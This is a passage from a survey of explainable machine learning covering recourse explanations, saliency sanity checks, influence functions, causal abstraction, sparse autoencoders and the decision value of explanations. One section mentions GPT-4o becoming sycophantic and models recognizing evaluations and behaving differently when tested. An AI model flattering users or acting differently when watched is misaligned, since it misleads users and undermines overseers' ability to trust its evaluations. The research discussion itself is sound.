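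Advice to change a responsive feature may still be poor if it doesn't specify the direction and amount. One borrower who was using 99% of the available credit could get approved by reducing this to 66%, but not by reducing it to 55%. Another, who earned $4,100 a month, could get approved with no other change if that income fell by at least $581. The responsiveness score doesn't show which direction helps, because it counts changes in both. It also treats every feasible change as equally likely, although few borrowers would consider earning less.

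Cheon and colleagues suggest using responsiveness scores to choose the reasons. They also suggest withholding explanations from people whose decision can't change, while alerting developers or regulators. Using the scores is good for notices whose aim is recourse, but withholding explanations conflicts with the notices' other purposes. In one of their examples, a model rejects everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Those applicants can do nothing to get approved, but they have a strong interest in learning that their age was the reason.

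### Why good advice can't always be stable

A bank might want its explanations to be both useful and robust, meaning that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models, explanations cannot be both.

They treat an attribution φ(x) as an arrow that shows in which direction to change each feature. A person at x can move by at most a distance δ and wants to improve the result by some amount. An attribution method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever such an improvement is within reach, the arrow points towards a place that provides it:

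φ(x) = α · (y − x), with α > 0 and y a reachable point that is good enough

Recourse sensitivity doesn't restrict the length of the attribution vector φ(x), and it allows any vector when no good enough input is within reach. Robustness means that φ is continuous, so it doesn't jump when x changes slightly. The theorem is that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

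Their example is f(x) = x². Suppose people want to raise f by at least 1 and can move by at most 2. Someone at x = 1 has to move right, because moving left by 2 leads to −1, where f is the same. Someone at −1 has to move left. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. The arrow is therefore negative at −1 and positive at 1, and if it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. An arrow of zero gives no direction, even though everyone in between could reach the goal. Any method must therefore either jump, giving opposite directions to two almost identical people, or give no direction to someone who could have reached the goal.

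SmoothGrad's averaged gradient is 2x here, so at x = 0 it is zero and gives no direction in which to change the input. Counterfactual explanations always give a useful direction, so they must change discontinuously at some inputs. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this theorem covers every attribution method, including one that uses the difference between a counterfactual and the original input as its attribution.

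Fokkema and colleagues also give a more practical example, inspired by a co-author's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If they are equally bright, making the background darker or lighter would help, but the gradient is zero everywhere. For one such rejected photo, the attribution methods they tested produced flat maps that did not help.

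The theorem does not apply to every model. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the nearest accepted input is unique and changes continuously with x. The lender's logistic regression has a convex accepted set because it accepts everyone on one side of a flat boundary. Adding a squared feature can make the set non-convex, and then a small change in x can make the nearest accepted input jump.

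Fokkema and colleagues say that if a bank has to choose, it should prioritise recourse. The advice then jumps only where two different changes are equally good, but for anyone near such a point, a small correction to their record may reverse it. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people all the directions that work instead of one. In the x² example, everyone between −0.75 and 0.75 would learn that they can move in either direction, so two neighbours in that range would get the same answer.

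## Explanations used to repair a model

While a loan applicant can change only the inputs to the bank's model, a developer can change its training data, its weights (the parameters on the connections between units), and its activations (the values the units pass on while the model runs). An explanation that recommends one of these changes contains a claim that someone could refute.

| What the developer changes | What the explanation claims | What would refute it |
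|---|---|---|
| Training data | Without these examples, the model would not make the error | A model retrained without them makes the same error |
| Weights | These weights produce this behaviour and little else | After an edit to them, the behaviour persists or unrelated behaviour changes too |
| Activations | This part of the network carries a certain quantity | Someone replaces the part's value during a run and gets a different output from the one the claim predicts |

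A saliency map highlights influential pixels but does not indicate which of these changes to make. Developers still use such maps to look for faults, and Julius Adebayo and his co-authors published three sets of tests that examine whether the maps help.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

A saliency map that would look the same for any model can't help anyone find a fault in a particular one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that reflects how images relate to their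 labels should differ from the map for a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using any model. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions no longer agreed with the original ones, which a developer who only looked at the pictures could have missed.

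Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later pointed out, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that most of the test images showed a single object in the centre. An untrained network may also respond mainly to that object, in which case its map should look like the trained network's. They built tasks without this problem, such as pairs of photographs in which only one picture determines the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the tests on these tasks. For an espresso next to a baboon, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but highlighted both pictures in networks that had not learned the task.

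Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how these checks are scored. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for two maps of random noise, so a method that returned noise would get an excellent score. They also argue that a faithful map should keep part of its pattern when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. When they instead tested the maps by covering parts of the images and measuring the change in the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient.

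Both critiques are consistent with the requirement that a map depend on the model. The tests can still rule out a method on a task where the right maps are known to differ, but they rank the remaining methods poorly.

### Planted bugs

For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether feature attributions would reveal them.

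| Planted fault | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|
| Every bird in the training data appears against the sky, every dog in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
| 10% of the training images have the wrong label | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much like maps from a model trained with the right label |
| Some weights go back to random values | Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed |
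| The model gets images of a kind it never trained on | The maps often looked like those from a suitable model, although the ranking of pixels usually differed |

The background result is the most encouraging, but one of its two scores is generous because the researchers built the reference map partly from each method's own map of the background alone. Against that reference, the 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 out of 1. Against a reference that gave all the credit to the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

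The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three attribution methods. The model trained on mislabelled images got 1, 2 and 1, but the testers overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as their reason. The model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that its map highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the model anyway.

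Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions in a field where they can't recognize a wrong answer. A tester who knows dogs can see without a heat map that a model has confused two breeds, but might need one to spot an error on X-rays.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In the third set of tests, from *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, after adding a hospital tag to all the images of one age group. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background as the shortcut instead of the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to images from other groups moved more than 85% of them into the tagged group, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every shortcut tested. They repeated the tests with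 knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

For the hand X-rays with the tag, they compared maps in three ways:

- When the image contained the tag, the faulty model's maps matched an ideal map of the tag with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. A developer who suspects the tag can therefore confirm the suspicion.
- When the image did not contain the tag, the maps of the faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers concluded that these maps would not alert anyone to the tag. A developer would also rarely have a normal model to compare with.
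- When the normal model got an image with the tag, its maps still matched the ideal map of the tag with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. This is a false alarm, because the normal model did not rely on the tag.

The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

In a study with 200 people, participants again rated whether they would recommend a model. Those who did not know about possible shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested: SmoothGrad, TCAV (which tests user-chosen concepts) and a ranking of training images. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants whom the researchers had warned about shortcuts, only those with TCAV gave it a median of 2.

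*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same situation and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A measure can detect a difference between a faulty model's explanations and a sound model's even if a person looking at one explanation would not know what was wrong.

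### Influence functions

Influence functions explain a prediction by pointing to the training examples behind it, so they suggest an action directly: remove the example, or correct its label. They estimate how a result f, such as the loss on a test case, would change if someone removed one example z and retrained the model:

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) shows how the loss on z depends on the parameters, and ∇f shows how the result depends on them. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss and measures how strongly the other data constrain the parameters.

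Suppose a model predicts the same number of monthly support calls for every phone customer, and its four training records are 1, 2, 3 and 10 calls. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 4. For a new customer who calls twice a month, the loss is ½ · (2 − 4)² = 2. Here H is 1, ∇f is 4 − 2 = 2, and ∇ℓ(z) is 4 − z, so the estimate for the record of 10 calls is ¼ · 2 · (−6) = −3.

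| Record removed | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| 10 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The estimates have the right signs and order but the wrong sizes. They would lead a developer to check the record of 10 calls first. If the record is a typing error, the developer can correct it. If it describes a real customer, removing it would improve this one prediction but make the data less accurate.

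Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) reports that they flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples and showed that influence functions help to find the wrong labels. Feature attributions failed to reveal wrong labels in the 2020 tests.

### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

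A robot that learns by imitation trains on recordings of people doing a task. Some recordings can make the robot worse, even if they all show success. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to find these recordings. The researchers let the trained robot attempt the task, score each attempt as 1 for success or −1 for failure, and estimate how much each recording influenced the robot's actions. A recording gets a high score if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and a low score if it did so for failed attempts. They then drop the lowest-scoring recordings and retrain the robot.

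The best-known result is that a robot did better with a third of the data. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of an explanation leading to a practical improvement. The figure comes from one simulated task, in which two robot arms move an object. A model retrained on fewer than 33% of the 300 recordings succeeded more often than the official version of the same type of model. This result used a variant of the method that adds a separate score for the quality of the recordings. In an easier lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough. In a third task, removing almost any recording made the robot worse.

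The experiments with a real robot arm are more informative about shortcuts. In one, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. In the training data, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. The robot learned to pull horizontally when it saw white, even if there was a book on top, which then fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of attempts. The method gave low scores to recordings of horizontal pulls against white, and after retraining without them, the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts.

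The method needed no prior information about the background. Agia and colleagues had attempts in which the shortcut had already caused failures, which seems to explain the difference from the 2022 tests, where people could not find unknown shortcuts. A hospital would have no such failures to trace if all its test images came from one scanner.

In another experiment, the robot had learned to push a bin under a shelf, but a hidden change in the bin's weight made pushing fail every time. The method shifted the training data towards recordings in which people picked the bin up, and success rose from zero to between 84% and 88%. The variant with the quality score, which had done best in simulation, kept the robot pushing because it rated the pick-up recordings as poor when they were only more varied. Each success rate comes from 25 attempts. The method adds up the influence of single recordings,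 so it can miss pairs that matter only together.

### Influence in language models

The formula is harder to apply to a language model. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and H is far too large to compute, so researchers use approximations. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. Researchers can check the estimates directly with the linear datamodeling score, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes. They retrain the model on random subsets of the data and test whether the attributions predict the retrained models' outputs.

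In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether influential examples affect the behaviour they supposedly explain. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern. For example, English speakers say "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs. When it was retrained without the relevant sentences, this fell to 54%, close to chance, so the model had learned the pattern mainly from those sentences.

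The researchers then took the pairs that only the full model got right and checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. With the best approximation, the share was 86% for the easiest of four patterns, about half for two others, including "anymore", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the influential sentences that lacked the pattern were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

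Facts were harder to remove. The researchers deleted sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many sentences about rarer names. In a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts that the training data supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. For the facts that the model lost, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A developer who wants a model to forget a fact therefore can't rely on deleting the sentences that state it, whether an influence function or a keyword search finds them.

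Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and influence estimates are sensitive to randomness in training. They warn that errors in these estimates could matter outside research if a company used influence scores to decide which authors to pay for their data.

### Swapping values inside a network

Researchers who study a network's internals often claim that one part of it represents some quantity. Causal abstraction gives such a claim a testable meaning. It pairs the network with a simple algorithm and requires that changing a part of the network have the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

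Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone claims that one part of it holds x + y. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and get 6. We then run it on (4, 5, 6), record the value of that part, and rerun the network on (1, 2, 3) with the recorded value substituted. If the claim is right, the part now holds 9 instead of 3. The network should then add z, which is still 3, and output 12; any other output refutes the claim.

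An output of 12 doesn't prove the claim, however. Each number in the second input is 3 higher than in the first, so a part that holds any two of the three numbers would also give 12. Taking the value from a run on (4, 7, 10) separates them:

| What the part holds | Output with the value from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the value from (4, 7, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
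| y | 9 | 11 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 16 |
| y + z | 12 | 18 |

Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted output. Unlike a saliency map, the claim can fail on any pair, and the failures show which inputs it doesn't hold for.

Editing a layer's weights to change a fact also assumes that those weights store the fact. Meng and colleagues' experiment with the Space Needle found internal states that carry the information behind the answer "Seattle", but this doesn't show that the weights of the same layer store it. A developer who edits those weights still has to check that reworded questions get the new answer and that answers about Seattle's other landmarks haven't changed. Orgad and colleagues see targeted repairs of this kind as among the most useful things interpretability could offer, but describe them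 as "not yet fully practical".

### Several explanations that pass

Two different claims about how a network calculates its output can both pass every possible swap. Suppose the network has three units that store x, y and z, and an output unit that adds them. One researcher claims that the network first computes x + y, held in the first two units, and then adds z. Another claims that it first computes y + z, held in the last two, and then adds x. If we replace the values of the first two units with those from another run, the output is always what the first researcher predicts, and the same is true of the last two units and the second researcher's prediction. Both claims pass every test, even though the network doesn't compute either partial sum.

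*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that incompatible explanations of the same small trained network can all meet the usual criteria. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) studied the rule that translates between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. If the rule can be arbitrarily complicated, nearly any network can be matched with any algorithm, and the rule itself can do the calculation that the explanation credits to the network.

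One reply is to restrict the translation in advance, for example by requiring a quantity to lie along a single direction in the activations. This excludes the extreme cases but not the example above, because the sum of the first two units and the sum of the last two are each a single direction. Another reply, in line with *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is to report all the explanations that pass.

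The ambiguity often doesn't matter for repairs, because both researchers can correctly predict what happens when someone changes the units they describe. A developer who needs to change the output can use either account. Problems arise when the developer tries changes that haven't been tested. For example, someone who believes the network computes x + y might look for a unit that holds the partial sum and try to reuse it elsewhere, but no such unit exists.

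### Features that random networks also have

In language models, researchers often look for directions instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates the activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with most of the z equal to zero

Each direction d is a "feature", and researchers label it by looking at the texts for which its z is large. A developer who finds a feature labelled "flattery" could reduce its strength. This repair depends on the model using the feature and on the label being right.

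*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-weights test of 2018 to this method. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature and tried to use the description to pick out the words that activate it. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models' features, and the gap was narrower for larger models. But the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, and unlike those in the trained models, they did not become more complex in later layers.

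Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They set either its directions or the patterns that activate those directions to random values and kept them fixed, or they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
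| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Another test used artificial activations created from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common.

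If partly random features work as well as learned ones for editing a model, a successful edit shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the sparse autoencoder has found a concept the model uses. In defense of sparse autoencoders, the baseline isn't purely random, because a direction that can turn up to 37 degrees from its random start can still learn something.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

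A developer can also repair a model without explaining it. To make a language model flatter users less, the developer could prompt it to be critical or fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares such methods with steering, which changes the model's activations along a chosen direction as it runs. Orgad and colleagues report its main finding as being that prompting and fine-tuning often do better than interpretability methods.

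In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recalls that people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with better training and a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation). As far as the public knows, no one traced the problem to particular weights or activations. Potts, himself an interpretability researcher, concludes that the field did not yet have a success story in safety.

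He rejects the broader claim that interpretability never improves models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and more recently causal abstraction led to better ways of steering language models. If he had to judge a model's risks, he would rely mostly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest in studying its internals, because he expects behavioural tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise.

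Comparing methods by how well they steer a model also leaves out two limits of prompting. A developer can write a prompt against flattery only after noticing the flattery, and can't use that prompt to identify which training examples caused it.

### Pragmatism and curiosity

Research groups have drawn different conclusions from these results. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now chooses work by its likely impact. The team tests ideas on proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems but give measurable results on today's models. His first example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Behavioural tests are weak here because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. Orgad and colleagues likewise count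 Anthropic's 2025 analysis of internal activations, part of a safety audit of Claude, among the examples with demonstrated practical use.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, but they don't ask every study to have an immediate use. They cite David Bau, who defended curiosity-driven research in 2025, on the point that foundational work may lead to practical uses later. One of their examples is a 2021 study in which Geva and colleagues described certain layers of language models as a memory that pairs keys with values. Geva and colleagues recommended no particular action, but later researchers used the idea to build methods for editing a model's facts.

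Nanda's proxy tasks and Bau's curiosity both depend on finding out whether an explanation is true, so the two sides agree on more than the labels suggest. A practical task is a demanding test of an explanation, because a repair based on a wrong explanation will often fail. However, success on the task does not establish that the explanation is true, since prompting can work without any explanation of the model, and partly random features can work even when the explanation is wrong.

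## Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

The phone company's marketing team has to decide whether to send fewer emails. It will not retrain a model or edit its weights. An explanation is useful to the team if it leads to a better decision than the forecasts alone would. Several recent papers propose standards of this kind and often call explanations that meet them "actionable", though the word's meaning varies between papers.

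### Meanings of "actionable"

In research on recourse, an explanation is actionable if it helps a person get a different decision from a model. Orgad and colleagues use the word more broadly, calling interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not have made otherwise. Those decisions must also serve a purpose outside interpretability research, such as making a model safer or more accurate.

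They grade such work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a remark that the findings could help safety research to full implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A detailed proposal for training models more efficiently is high in concreteness but low in validation until someone tries it.

Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to specify who should act, because different people can do different things.

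| Audience | Example of an action | What the audience needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of single training examples; methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy a model | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Experts in a field, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning; improve how they work | Explanations in terms of features they know |
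| End users | Trust or override an output | Reasons in everyday language; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Their checklist has six steps: define a problem, identify the audience, propose concrete actions, carry them out and measure the effects, work with realistic models and data, and judge success by practical results. The last step includes comparing the action with simpler methods such as prompting, and checking that it works in other settings and does not damage the model's other abilities. The field still needs to improve. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough.

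The word "otherwise" makes the definition hard to meet. If the marketing team already planned to cut emails, a ranking with emails at the top changed nothing. But a changed decision can also be worse, as when a misleading heat map leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. A concrete explanation therefore has little value unless it has been validated.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call a definition of interpretability actionable if researchers can use it to test and design models. They propose four conditions, named symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

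Suppose a model looks at a photograph of the two switches in the earlier lamp example and predicts whether the lamp is on, which it is when exactly one switch is up. The model is interpretable to a particular person if it has all four symmetries:

- *Inference equivariance*: the person can predict the model's output.
- *Information invariance*: a much shorter description of the input keeps everything that matters for the prediction. Here the positions of the two switches can replace thousands of pixels.
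- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's concepts cover the same objects as the person's, so both count the same switches as "up".
- *Structural invariance*: the model belongs to a class of models that the person can reason with.

We can write inference equivariance as

translate(f(x)) = h(translate(x))

where f is the model and h is the person's mental model of it. Running the model and putting its answer into the person's words must give the same result as describing the photograph in the person's words and letting the person work out the answer.

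Structural invariance depends on the person. Barbiero and colleagues compare a student who can only add up a score for each feature with a researcher who can also adjust for combinations. If either switch alone raises the student's score enough to predict that the lamp is on, both together raise it further, so the student wrongly predicts that the lamp is on when both switches are up. The researcher can subtract something for that combination and get all four cases right. The same model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

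The other conditions also make the first practical to check. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30, while two switches have only four combinations. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that traditional feature attributions fail the test because they explain predictions in terms of the original inputs. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts people have chosen and then base the final prediction on them, have concept-closure invariance by construction.

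Murphy argued in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions already refer to a particular user. However, they take the user's possible mental models as given, and finding out what a real doctor can reason with is a research project in itself.

Meeting the four conditions also doesn't ensure a good decision. A nurse could predict every output of the thermometer model described earlier and still wrongly believe that fever is more common in cold rooms.

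### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information for a decision. They start with the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the available actions, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. The value of some information v is then

E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] ] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

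where E stands for the expected value. The formula compares the best average payoff for someone who sees v before acting with the best average payoff for someone who knows only the overall probabilities.

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff of a biopsy is 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. We can set the payoff of no biopsy to 0.5. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease, and a radiograph shows a shadow in 30 of those 40 and in 10 of the 60 healthy patients.

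| Rule | Total payoff for 100 patients | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 40 × 1 + 60 × 0 | 0.40 |
| Biopsy no one | 100 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Biopsy patients with a shadow | 30 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 60 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

Without the radiographs, the best choice is to biopsy no one. With them, a patient with a shadow has a 75% chance of having the disease and a patient without one has a 17% chance, so the doctor should biopsy only patients with a shadow. The radiographs are worth 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 per patient.

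Now suppose a program adds a heat map that marks the shadow. For an ideal reasoner the map is worth nothing. Someone who has the radiograph already has everything the program used to draw the map, so the patients with a marked shadow are the same 40 as before, with the same 75% risk. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation z that is computed from the features x and the prediction ŷ, if the person already has both:

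P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

If the person has all of the model's inputs, even the prediction adds nothing.

The proof assumes a reasoner who, unlike real doctors, notices everything in the radiograph and knows exactly how it relates to the disease. If a tired doctor overlooks half of the shadows, 15 in sick patients and 5 in healthy ones, the average payoff is (15 + 80 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.55. A heat map that makes the doctor notice every shadow raises the average to 0.60. People who recommend explanations of this kind therefore assume that users don't make full use of the information they already have.

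The result also doesn't apply to people who lack some of the inputs. A loan officer who sees only a score can use an explanation to learn that the applicant has paid late. The result doesn't apply to someone who wants to learn about the model itself either, because no one can tell from a photograph alone how a developer trained the classifier.

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which the doctor's case can illustrate:

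- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the features, which is 0.10 here.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this that people's own decisions don't yet capture. The doctor already reaches 0.55, so 0.05 is left.
- The behavioural value is the change that an experiment finds when people get the explanation. It is 0.05 if the heat map works perfectly. If the map instead persuades the doctor to biopsy everyone, the payoff falls to 0.40 and the value is −0.15.

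Researchers can estimate the theoretic value before they have an explanation, and the human-complementary value after a pilot study without explanations. If either is close to zero, there is little point in testing explanations on that task. Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12 for real chest radiographs with the same payoffs. On their own, similar past cases were more informative about the disease than LIME or SHAP explanations, but every kind of explanation was far less informative than the features.

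These numbers depend on the payoffs, which somebody has to choose. The biopsy example gives 0.5 for leaving a patient alone whether or not the patient is sick, although most doctors would consider missing a disease much worse than sparing a healthy patient a biopsy. Guo and colleagues suggest using the worst case over a range of payoffs when people disagree. That handles the uncertainty, but it may make a useful explanation look worthless because it doesn't help under one of the payoffs.

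### Three levels of evaluation

Experiments with doctors are expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in their real task. In a human-grounded evaluation, laypeople do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed score, such as the result of a deletion test, and involves no people.

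Tests that use a substitute for the real task are useful only if their results carry over to it. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that the results often don't carry over. Neither people's opinions of explanations nor how well the explanations helped them predict a model's output showed how well the explanations would help with actual decisions. The earlier experiment in which students predicted a model's output from anchors is human-grounded, so it doesn't show whether anchors improve decisions.

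*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link the levels. Researchers would treat a score such as stability or sparsity as a hypothesis about a particular task, then test whether people make better decisions when an explanation scores better. If they do, researchers could use the score in place of tests with people in later work on that task.

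Using real experts does not guarantee a useful result either. In a study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists predicted from recorded operations whether a patient's oxygen level would become dangerously low. They did better with the model's predictions and SHAP explanations than on their own. But Amarasinghe and colleagues note that nobody got the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

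### Experiments on decisions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a different problem with the early successes. Explanations had raised people's accuracy mainly in tasks where the AI was much better than they were, and where the AI alone would have been more accurate than the two together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right on their own and 75% with help, while the AI alone got 87%.

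Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. In every condition, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

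The researchers also tried explaining only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and explaining the alternative too when it was not. This did not significantly improve accuracy over other explanations.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the beer and book review data, along with data from Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
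|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

Random highlighting helped with the hotel reviews almost as much as LIME did, and the intervals overlap, so the improvement, though real, is weak evidence that LIME's choice of words mattered. The framework would have predicted the poor result for the product reviews, because the explanations added almost no information about the right answer to what people's own judgments already contained. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions made with AI help.

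People may not even read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation, while others got highlighting, a bar chart or text showing which features mattered. The researchers set the AI to be right in 11 of 15 cases.

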